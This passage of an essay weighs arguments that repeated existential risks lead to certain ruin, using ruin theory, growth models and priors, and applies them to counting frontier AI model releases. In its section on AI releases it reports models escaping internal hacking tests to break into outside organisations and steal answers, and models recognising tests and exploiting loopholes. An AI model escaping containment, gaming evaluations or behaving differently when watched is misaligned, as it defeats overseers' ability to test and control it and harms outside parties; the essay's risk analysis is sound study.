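Making copies is one way to keep a risk falling. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on one hard drive and adds another each year, keeping the drives in separate places and replacing any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever, because the chance that every drive fails in the same year halves each year. But this works only if the drives fail independently. If there is a fixed yearly chance of losing every copy at once, for example because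 a giant comet hits the planet, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

### What classical ruin theory proves

Taleb and colleagues attribute their claim that repeated risk ends in certain ruin to "the ruin theorems" and cite a textbook called *Ruin Probabilities*. But classical ruin theory is mostly about calculating the probability of ruin, which is often well below 1.

Consider a gambler who has 50 units and bets one unit at a time against a casino with unlimited funds, with a 51% chance of winning each bet. Let r be the chance that the gambler's fortune ever falls one unit below its present level. With probability 0.49 the gambler loses the next bet and the fall happens at once. With probability 0.51 the gambler wins, and the fortune then has to fall by two units, one after the other, which has probability r². Therefore

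r = 0.49 + 0.51r².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 49/51. The odds favour the gambler, so the fortune tends to rise and may never fall below its present level. That rules out 1 and leaves 49/51, or about 0.961. For the gambler to go broke, the fortune has to fall by one unit fifty times, and the chance of that is (49/51)^50, or about 13.5%. The gambler therefore has about an 86.5% chance of being able to play forever.

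A gambler with favourable odds can avoid ruin because the risk of going broke falls as winnings accumulate. With 250 units, the chance of ever going broke is only about 1 in 22,000. If the gambler instead spends everything above 100 units, ruin becomes certain even with the same odds. A run of 100 losses would then always bankrupt the gambler, and the chance that the next 100 bets all lose stays at about 1 in 10^31.

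Insurers face a similar problem with losses of varying size. In a model that the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903 and the mathematician Harald Cramér later developed, an insurer starts with a reserve u, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random. If the premiums do no more than cover the average claims, ruin is certain. If they exceed the average claims, and the claims have a sufficiently thin tail, then

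chance of ever going bankrupt ≤ e^(−Ru).

R is the positive number for which e^(R × (claims − premiums)), averaged over a year, equals 1. When the reserves, u, are large, the chance of bankruptcy is close to a constant times e^(−Ru). The gambler's 13.5% comes from the same formula, with R equal to ln(51/49), or about 0.04, and u equal to 50.

Because the reserve appears in the exponent, increasing it sharply reduces the chance of bankruptcy. Suppose premiums exceed average claims by 10% and claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. An insurer with a reserve of 50 times the average claim then has about a 1% chance of ever going bankrupt. Doubling the reserve reduces this to about 0.01%.

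If claims are fat-tailed, no suitable R exists, because the average of e^(R × claims) is infinite for every positive R. The chance of bankruptcy then falls much more slowly as the reserve grows. When claims follow a power law with an exponent of 2, doubling an already large reserve only halves the chance of bankruptcy. Bankruptcy tends to come from one enormous claim, often with little warning, whereas an insurer with thin-tailed claims usually goes bankrupt after a long run of bad luck. Even so, bankruptcy is not certain as long as the average claim is finite and the premiums exceed it. If the average claim is infinite, as it is for a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, bankruptcy is certain whatever the premium.

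Taleb and his co-authors could correctly reply that extinction is not like losing one unit from a purse of fifty. Their conclusion follows for someone who repeatedly takes the same risk of losing everything, such as the one-in-ten-thousand risk in their example. But it depends on the risk staying the same, and ruin theory does not show that it will. Humanity may have an equivalent of the gambler's winnings, such as wealth or knowledge that makes later exposures less dangerous.

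### State risk and step risk

Whether humanity's risk will fall depends partly on its source. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up with the time spent in a condition, from step risk, which comes from each move to a new one. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk because every year brings another chance of war. The first trial of an unfamiliar technology poses a step risk, which is the same whether the trial happens this year or in fifty years, unless people use the time to make it safer.

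Someone crossing a field under shellfire is safer running, because the risk grows with each minute in the open. In a minefield the risk comes from each footstep, so running does not reduce it and may increase it by making the runner careless.

Most real situations combine the two. Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, and humanity could reach a perfectly safe world by developing ten new technologies, each with a 1% step risk. The table shows the cumulative risk at different speeds, including one so hasty that it doubles the risk of every step.

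| Course | Risk of each step | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps over 1,000 years | 1% | 66.7% |
| Ten steps over 100 years | 1% | 18.2% |
| Ten steps over 10 years | 1% | 10.5% |
| Ten steps over 10 years, in haste | 2% | 19.1% |
| No steps | None | 9.5% after 100 years, 63.2% after 1,000, certain in the limit |

Refusing every step is the safest course for about 110 years. After that, taking the steps within a decade at 1% risk each would have been safer, and after about 200 years, so would taking them over a century. Going faster reduces the total risk a great deal if each step stays as safe, but if haste doubles the risk of each step, taking them in a decade is slightly riskier than taking them over a century.

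Ruin arguments against new technology usually include only the risk from each step forward. They conclude that we should accept no exposure, but that is impossible in this example because each year without a step also carries a risk of ruin. The example's most doubtful assumption is that the steps lead to a perfectly safe world.

### How growth could lower the risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, further technological progress can also reduce the risk of extinction. Economists who weigh the benefits of technology against this risk have often assumed that stagnation is safe, an assumption Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

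Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* first models state risk alone, with each level of technology having its own hazard rate. When time is continuous, the sum of the risks becomes the area under a graph of the hazard rate over time, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−area). Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this area "cumulative risk", although it is a total of hazard rates and can exceed 1. Surviving forever is possible only if the area is finite, the continuous version of the finite-sum condition.

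Halting technological progress fails this test. If technology stops at a level where the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the area under the hazard curve grows by 0.001 every year without end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than it is today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such setbacks kept recurring, one of those repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

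Faster progress along the same path reduces the time spent at each stage. If humanity takes a century to pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the stage carries a 9.5% risk of extinction. If it takes fifty years, the risk is 4.9%. In this model, speeding up progress does not make survival less likely, although the hazard rate may rise sooner and people living at the time may think otherwise.

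A permanent acceleration can even make survival possible where it was impossible before. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% divided by the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the yearly risks are those in the last row of the first table, and ruin is certain. If it grows in proportion to the square of time, the yearly risks have a finite sum, and the cumulative risk is only about 1.6%.

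These results concern only the chance of surviving forever. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, that chance is zero at any speed, so acceleration does no harm by this measure. But acceleration can still shorten a civilization's life expectancy, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. A world that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that moved on quickly to a permanent 1% would last about a century.

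The model also assumes that all technology speeds up together, which rarely happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates but safety measures improve only at their old pace. The acceleration then makes a finite area infinite and lowers the chance of survival to zero. They point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of a deadly pandemic more than changing the speed of all research would.

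### Why richer societies might buy more safety

None of this gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a government that can give up some consumption for safety, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection systems. They assume that new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless the government responds.

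In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety because its people badly need everything they produce. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose from extinction, so the government spends a growing share of output on safety. The hazard rate rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution too.

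Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find three outcomes.

- If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever.
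- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1 divided by time, which is too slow, and ruin is certain.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a fixed level above zero, and ruin is again certain.

The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, a central estimate from economic research. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. The resulting chance of surviving forever is about 65%. This is more an illustration than a forecast, because some of the other values were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

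In the same simulation, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. By similar arithmetic, a ten-year pause at today's hazard rate would lower that chance from 65% to roughly 64.4%. Permanent stagnation eventually leads to extinction in this model, but a temporary pause could be worthwhile if it made later technology even slightly safer.

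The optimistic outcome depends on two further conditions. First, holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety must always reduce the risk. Otherwise, people can survive only by letting their consumption fall toward zero. Second, technology must keep growing fast enough. With the values in the simulation, ruin would be certain if technology grew no faster than the fifth power of time, although growth at any steady percentage would eventually outpace this.

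Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, weakens the case for speed. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. Doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because people have less time to check each experiment, the total doubles. If all the risk comes from new development, stopping completely is the safest course.

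Safety spending can make speed more attractive even here, but this result comes partly from assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business publication, quotes a passage from the 2025 version about the two kinds of risk combined. According to the passage, if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, there may be a limit to how fast growth should be, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The article draws a much bolder lesson for executives, that they cannot wait risk out and have to "outrun" it.

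That goes further than the model supports, because a safest rate above zero could still be lower than the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also deny that they are arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing about strict regulation sooner.

### Whether a safer period is coming

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If Sagan was right, humanity may be exposed to high risk only a few times. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines the claim that risk will stay high for some centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He mainly argues against the view that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, which he thinks depends on this claim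 when present risk is high.

For the claim to support that view, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk very low. At a risk of 20% per century, the figure Thorstad uses for pessimists, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. Even if the risk then fell to 0.1% per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another million years.

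Natural disasters probably set a minimum level of extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they cause extinction with a probability below 1 in 870,000 a year. At exactly that rate, extinction would become more likely than not after about 600,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calculations leave out natural disasters, so surviving "forever" in their model means that humanity never destroys itself.

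Thorstad doubts that extinction risk will drop. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Pessimists who expect risk to fall need to explain how humanity will learn to manage these dangers, and Thorstad finds their explanations weak.

Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord lists virtues that a civilization could acquire, such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that the likely gains are too small. Some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as they do. That might make safety twenty times as important to it, but pessimists need a far larger change. As for patience, voters may reject a government that cares much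 more about the distant future than they do.

Others hope that space settlement will protect humanity, a strategy that resembles Eubanks's idea of keeping copies in separate places. Asteroids are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks, so removing it would hardly change the total. Settlements protect against the larger, human-made risks only if a disaster on one planet cannot spread to the others, but an engineered disease or a hostile AI might travel wherever people do.

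Thorstad thinks the economic argument is probably the best of those he discusses, though he leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period by managing other risks. He criticises an earlier model that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that model, risk grows with consumption, as pollution does, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The model also assumes that society can become safer by moving workers and research into safety, but safety research can be dangerous too. Ord thinks it would be a bad idea to develop a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth, because it could also send one towards it.

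His other objection is that the model assumes governments make the best possible choices. Safety from extinction benefits every country, including those that pay nothing for it, so each would prefer to leave the cost to others. Short election cycles add to the problem, because most of the benefits come long after the politicians who approve the spending have left office.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that people have largely asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, but they believe their new model withstands Thorstad's criticism. They have a good answer on the source of danger, since the hazard rate in their model can still fall even though technology itself raises it. They also show that this result holds even if the government discounts the future heavily, and so cares little about distant generations.

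They have a weaker answer to the objection about governments. Their model has a single planner who bears the full loss from extinction, which removes the temptation to leave safety to other countries. They accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of faster growth, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

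Their model shows how the risk could fall, but Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that it will. This doubt supports the ruin argument's premise but does not prove it, because a lack of good reasons to expect a fall is not evidence that the risk will stay high. The doubt also weakens the case for refusing new technology to avoid ruin, because if existing dangers never fade, they will eventually cause ruin even without new inventions.

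## Whether AI model releases are repeated independent risks

Häggström's calculation treats each frontier model release as one exposure. At a 2% risk per release, ruin becomes more likely than not after 35 releases, which could take months or decades depending on what counts as a release. There are also good reasons to doubt that the releases are independent or equally risky.

### What counts as one exposure

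OpenAI released 43 models between 11 December 2025 and 19 November 2026, according to endoflife.date, a community website that tracks software support periods. Eighteen of these deal with speech or images. The other 25, for text and code, include small, cheap models and specialised ones for computer security. They span eight numbered versions, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, of which only GPT-6 began a new whole-number generation. Six of the eight brought a new strongest general model. GPT-5.3 came out only as chat and coding models, and OpenAI's *Changelog* presents GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time.

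| What counts as a release | OpenAI's total in about a year | Cumulative risk at 2% each | Time until ruin is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 43 | 58.1% | 10 months |
| Every model for text or code | 25 | 39.7% | 17 months |
| Every numbered version | 8 | 14.9% | 4 years |
| Every new strongest model | 6 | 11.4% | 6 years |
| Every whole-number generation | 1 | 2.0% | 35 years |

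A new transcription model does not carry the same risk as GPT-6 Astra. If someone estimates a 2% extinction risk for an advance as large as GPT-5, the figure applies only to advances of that size, and OpenAI makes about one a year. Compounding that 2% over every model released greatly overstates the cumulative risk.

Other companies add to the total. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as more capable than any it had made generally available. It has since described Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 similarly, according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. An unofficial list, *Anthropic models*, includes at least eleven Claude models newer than Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and the list predates Fable 5.2. In the summer of 2026, one Center for AI Safety newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, covered new models from three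 companies. With Google's Gemini 4 included, there are at least a dozen releases a year, even counting only each company's strongest models. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of ruin, ruin would be more likely than not within three years.

Two releases can also amount to one exposure. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a restricted group, but both run on the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. If the danger is that the underlying model itself behaves badly, the two releases are largely one exposure to it. The risk of misuse differs between them, however, because Fable 5 has safeguards that pass certain risky requests to a weaker model.

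A model can do harm before it is released, or even if it never is. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal hacking test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers. The most capable was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a count of releases would miss it. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, beginning as early as April.

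A released model also remains a source of risk for as long as people use it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) therefore combines state risk, which builds up with each month a model is in use, with step risk, which comes from each gain in capability. In this approach, the number of releases has no effect of its own. A company that divides one large advance into five small releases takes the same step risk, because the total gain in capability is the same.

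Counting months also accounts for exposures that end. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5 from its developer service on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after releasing it. But it cannot withdraw the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from people who have already downloaded it. For extinction risk, capability gained and months in use, including use inside the company, are probably better units than releases, though releases have the advantage that outsiders can count them.

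### When releases share a cause

Developers use similar methods to make their models safe, so one hidden flaw in those methods could affect many releases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a flaw exists. If it does, each release has a 50% chance of causing human extinction, and otherwise no release can. The first release then carries a risk of 10% × 50%, or 5%.

Someone who treated 30 such releases as independent would calculate a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. But catastrophe is possible only if the methods are flawed, so the true cumulative risk after n releases is

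10% × (1 − 0.5^n),

which never exceeds 10%.

| Release | Risk from this release, given survival so far | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk if releases were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 2.6% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| 3rd | 1.4% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| 5th | 0.34% | 9.7% | 22.6% |
| 10th | 0.011% | 9.99% | 40.1% |
| 30th | 1 in 10 billion | Just under 10% | 78.5% |

The risk falls from one release to the next, even though nobody makes the models safer, because each safe release is evidence that the methods have no flaw. After the first safe release, the chance of a flaw drops from 10% to 5.3%, and the risk of the second release is half that, or 2.6%. The risks have a finite sum, so by the test for falling risks, humanity has a chance of surviving forever. That chance is 90%, the probability that the methods were sound from the start.

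The formula for independent risks overstates the danger whenever releases share one unknown but constant risk, p. The correct chance of surviving n releases is the average of (1 − p)^n over the possible values of p, weighted by how likely each value is. This average is never lower than the formula's result for the average p, because a world with a very low p keeps surviving long after a world with the average p would probably have ended.

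The 10% ceiling holds only if there is just one possible flaw. If developers used five different sets of safety methods in turn, each with an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the cumulative risk would approach 41%. The repeated risk would then come from adopting each new set of methods, not from each release.

A flaw may also stay hidden until models are capable enough for it to cause harm. Suppose the flaw in the example cannot cause harm until the 21st release. The first 20 releases then provide no evidence about whether it exists, and the 21st carries the full 5% risk. The cumulative risk still never exceeds 10%.

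Dependence between releases can also make later ones more dangerous. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that, according to the Center for AI Safety, noted that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. If models build their successors, a flaw in one could pass to the next, and a world that survived the first release would face greater danger from the second.

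### The 1945 fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air, which could spread around the Earth. Hans Bethe and other physicists calculated that the reaction would lose heat too fast to sustain itself. The United States exploded the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

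Before the first nuclear test, the laws of physics already determined whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody could rule out a mistake in the calculations. Suppose a physicist put the chance of a fatal mistake at one in a million. Governments went on to explode roughly 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If each explosion had carried an independent risk of one in a million, the cumulative risk would have been about 1 in 2,000. But if one explosion could not ignite the air, neither could another of the same kind, so nearly all the risk lay in the first test and the cumulative risk stayed close to one in a million.

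That reasoning applies only to bombs similar to the first. Hydrogen bombs were hundreds of times more powerful and used different fuel, so physicists had to rely on new calculations. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The air did not catch fire, but nine years of earlier tests had not revealed the mistake.

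Some questions about AI resemble the question of whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. A given training method either produces a controllable system at a given level of capability or it doesn't, and trying it might settle the matter. The risk of misuse is closer to a repeated throw of the dice, because a month without an attack doesn't settle what other people will attempt with the same model next month.

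### What survival can teach

In the example of the flawed methods, each release carried either a 50% risk or none. Someone who knows much less might regard every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. If p is unknown but constant, the chance of surviving n exposures is the average of (1 − p)^n over that whole range:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

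The chance of surviving one exposure is therefore 1/2, two exposures 1/3 and three exposures 1/4. Someone who has survived n exposures faces a risk of 1/(n + 2) on the next, so the risk falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/4, and so on. The sum of these risks is infinite, so ruin is still certain eventually, but it comes far more slowly than if p were known to be 50%. The chance of surviving 30 exposures is 1 in 31 with the uniform prior and about 1 in a billion with a known risk of 50%.

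The benefit comes from all the exposures sharing one unknown risk. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) describes a civilization that faces several unrelated threats and knows nothing about how dangerous each one is. Each threat has its own uniform prior, so surviving one gives no information about the next, and the chance of surviving N threats is 1/2^N, or 1 in 1,024 for ten threats. If all ten carried the same unknown risk, the chance would be 1 in 11.

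A uniform prior is extremely pessimistic about AI, since it gives the first release a 50% chance of ending the world. A milder prior, proportional to (1 − p)^98, puts most of its weight on low values of p and has a mean of 1%. With this prior, the chance of surviving n exposures is 99/(99 + n), which is 50% for 100 exposures and 9% for 1,000. If the risk were known to be 1%, the chances of survival would be 37% and about 1 in 23,000.

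Both priors make eventual ruin certain because they give no weight to p being exactly zero. In the example of the flawed methods, zero had a 90% probability, so the chance of surviving forever was also 90%. For any unknown constant risk, the chance of surviving forever equals the probability that the risk is zero. Whether repeated releases make ruin certain therefore depends on whether the risk might be zero, and a run of safe releases can never fully settle that.

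Survival is also unusual evidence because nobody would be left to observe a failure. An engineer who tests light bulbs sees some of them burn out and can calculate a failure rate. Anyone who counts past extinctions of humanity will find none, however dangerous the past was.

Philosophers disagree about what survivors may infer from a record of safe releases. Imagine 1,000 worlds, half with a 1% extinction risk per release and half with a 10% risk. After 30 releases, about 370 of the safer worlds and 21 of the more dangerous ones remain. One view is that survivors should be about 95% confident that they live in a safer world, because 370 of the 391 remaining worlds are safer ones. The opposing view is that survivors in either kind of world were bound to find an unbroken record, so they can't learn from it which kind they live in. The first view seems more plausible, since most survivors who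 bet on living in a safer world would win.

Other assumptions about observers can lead to a gloomier conclusion. Gerig and his co-authors suppose that a long-lived civilization contains a million times as many people as a short-lived one. If long-lived civilizations were common, most people would live in them, and few would live as early in their civilization's history as we do. Our early position is therefore evidence that most civilizations are short-lived. With a uniform prior over the share of civilizations that last, this lowers our own chance of lasting from 50% to about 7%. The effect disappears if we instead reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who might have existed. The three authors disagree about whether to reason this way.

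Smaller accidents avoid much of this difficulty because people survive to count them. If a fatal escape by an AI model would probably follow many harmless ones, the number of harmless escapes is some evidence of how close a fatal one is. But people may discover such accidents late, and the formula for learning from survival assumes that each exposure's result is known before the next begins. Anthropic learned of the April break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and it had released Fable 5 in the meantime.

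Past survival is also limited evidence about future releases because newer models differ from those that proved harmless. Suppose 40 models have caused no catastrophe, but only the last three are similar to the next one. With a uniform prior, the estimated risk of the next release is 1 in 42 if all 40 count as evidence, and 1 in 5 if only three do. We can't use a formula to determine how many count, because that depends on how much the models have changed.

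### Whether newer models are more dangerous

Models have recently changed a lot from one version to the next. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 can work on a loosely defined engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents (AI agents that carry out parts of the task). A model that works unsupervised for longer has more opportunities to do harm before anyone notices.

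Models' dangerous skills have also grown. In its system card (safety report) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes their hacking abilities as the strongest overall of any models it had released, and refers to "increased uncertainty" after the recent incidents in security tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, assessed the risk that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could contribute substantially to a chemical or biological catastrophe. According to the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio rated that risk very low for known weapons and low, but with substantial uncertainty, for new ones.

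The number of users has also grown, to at least 700 million people a week according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected, which weakens the evidence from every release that passed its tests.

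There is also evidence that models are becoming better behaved. Anthropic found substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping with misuse, in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was also about four times less likely to fail to mention flaws in its own code. This evidence covers only two consecutive versions and comes from their developer, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

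Monitoring has improved as well. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added automatic checks for misaligned behaviour, which can stop a conversation while people review it. In October, it let developers have a model approve or refuse an AI agent's requests to use certain tools. Similar precautions in every internal test might have caught the July escape sooner. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking abilities.

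Total risk can rise even when models behave better. If harmful actions become four times rarer per task while people give models ten times as many tasks, the number of harmful actions rises by a factor of 2.5. Each one may also do more damage if the model is more capable.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) shows how risk can rise even while safety research succeeds. The scenario covers the 18 months in which AI advances from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing the best human scientists. The hazard grows with capability, but a year of safety research at the usual level cuts it by almost two thirds at every later stage. Even so, the scenario assumes a 75% total chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios.

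Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months, so the average risk is about 2% a month for the first 15 months and about 29% a month after that. Someone who began with a uniform prior and saw 15 safe months would put the chance of catastrophe in the next three at 16%, but in this scenario it is 65%. The numbers are assumptions, but the example illustrates how misleading a good record can be when capability is growing quickly.

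In Gan's model of how to allocate computing power, moving some of it from customers to safety research early in the period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. AI could increase this effect by speeding up safety research. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of AI capability, which may be too pessimistic.

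The evidence that newer models could do more harm comes from large gains on many tests and from actual break-ins. The evidence that they are less likely to do harm is weaker, resting mainly on a few comparisons and on safeguards with a short record. The risk per release is therefore probably rising, though from a low level.

Anthropic's own assessments are consistent with that, though they are weak evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by models in use that summer would lead to catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had reviewed that report, called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. The change in wording may mean little, since the two statements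 had different authors and purposes.

### How to read a 10% estimate

Hubinger's much higher estimate for the future attracted more attention. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest at the danger. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or making an AI far more capable than humans act as people intend.

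The estimate is a cumulative risk for the decade. If it were exactly 10%, and the decade contained 30 independent releases with equal risks, the risk of each would be 1 − 0.9^(1/30), or about 0.35%. Mistaking 10% for the risk of each release would give a 96% chance of extinction over the 30 releases.

Thirty releases in a decade is three a year, well below the current pace. At a dozen a year, the same 10% risk over the decade comes to about 0.09% per release. A 2% risk for each of 30 releases implies a 45% chance of extinction over the decade. A critic who applies 2% to every release is therefore much more pessimistic than one who cites 10% for the decade, even though 2% sounds smaller.

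Hubinger probably thinks later releases carry more of the risk, since he considers existing models low-risk and worries about future systems that could improve themselves. Suppose the first 20 of the 30 releases carry a risk of 0.01% each. For the decade's total to reach 10%, each of the last ten must then carry about 1%, a hundred times as much. The average of 0.35% would be 35 times the risk of the next release but only about a third of the risk of the last.

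Other well-known estimates are harder to convert. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios gives no time limit for either figure, and Amodei's covers more than extinction. Axios also notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology.

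If that is what Hubinger's figure mostly expresses, much of the risk may depend on one shared unknown, whether anyone will find a way to control superintelligence. An independent 10% risk every decade would give a 65% chance of extinction within a century. But if people learned to control superintelligence in the first decade, later decades could be much safer, and the total risk might stay close to 10%.

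## Whether extinction outweighs every possible benefit

Taleb and colleagues give the strongest version of the premise that ruin outweighs any benefit. Their infinite-cost argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Extinction does infinite harm, because it lasts forever.
2. The expected harm of a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm. If the harm is infinite, so is the expected harm, for any probability above zero.
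3. The benefits of any action are finite.

Therefore, no benefit can justify an action that carries a risk of extinction.

The conclusion applies even to someone whose best estimate of the probability is zero. Taleb and colleagues point out that the expected harm is still infinite as long as that estimate might be wrong.

### Whether the harm is infinite

Permanence alone does not make a harm infinite. A pedestrian's death in a road accident is permanent, yet nobody thinks every car trip risks infinite harm. The pedestrian would have died eventually anyway, so the accident takes away only their remaining decades. Likewise, extinction takes away only the future humanity would otherwise have had, which is finite if humanity would eventually have died out from some other cause.

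The compounding argument implies that the expected loss from extinction is finite. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, ruin is certain in the long run, and humanity will last another 10,000 years on average. With a steady population of 8 billion, extinction today would eliminate an expected 80 trillion years of life. For a steady population, the expected loss is infinite only if the risk falls quickly enough, and the compounding argument depends on the risk not doing so. This makes it hard to reconcile the two arguments Taleb and colleagues give for refusing ruin, that small risks compound toward certainty and that the loss is infinite.

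Their other reason for calling the harm infinite is that losing everyone is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity. That is plausible, but it could be a million times as bad and still be finite.

### What follows if it is infinite

If extinction is infinitely bad, a risk of 10^-30 is as bad as a risk of 50%, because both have an infinite expected harm. By this reasoning, if physicists redesigned an experiment and cut its chance of destroying the world from 50% to 10^-30, a government that had to allow one of the two designs would have no reason to prefer the safer one. Safety research would be worthless unless it reduced the risk to exactly zero.

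Extinction does not outweigh every possible benefit, because humanity runs some risk of extinction whatever it does. An asteroid could strike in a world that has banned every dangerous technology, and someone could break the ban. If extinction counts as an infinite harm, acting and not acting both have infinite expected harm, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. Read's version of the principle applies only when some alternative avoids the risk of ruin, and strictly speaking no alternative does. Taleb and colleagues avoid the problem by treating natural risks as practically zero, but any chance of an infinite harm, however small, still has infinite expected harm.

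Economists have met the same difficulty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares a scenario without transformative AI (AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people) with one in which such AI brings rapid growth but may cause extinction. Under some assumptions about how people value wealth and the future, both scenarios have infinite value, so they cannot be compared.

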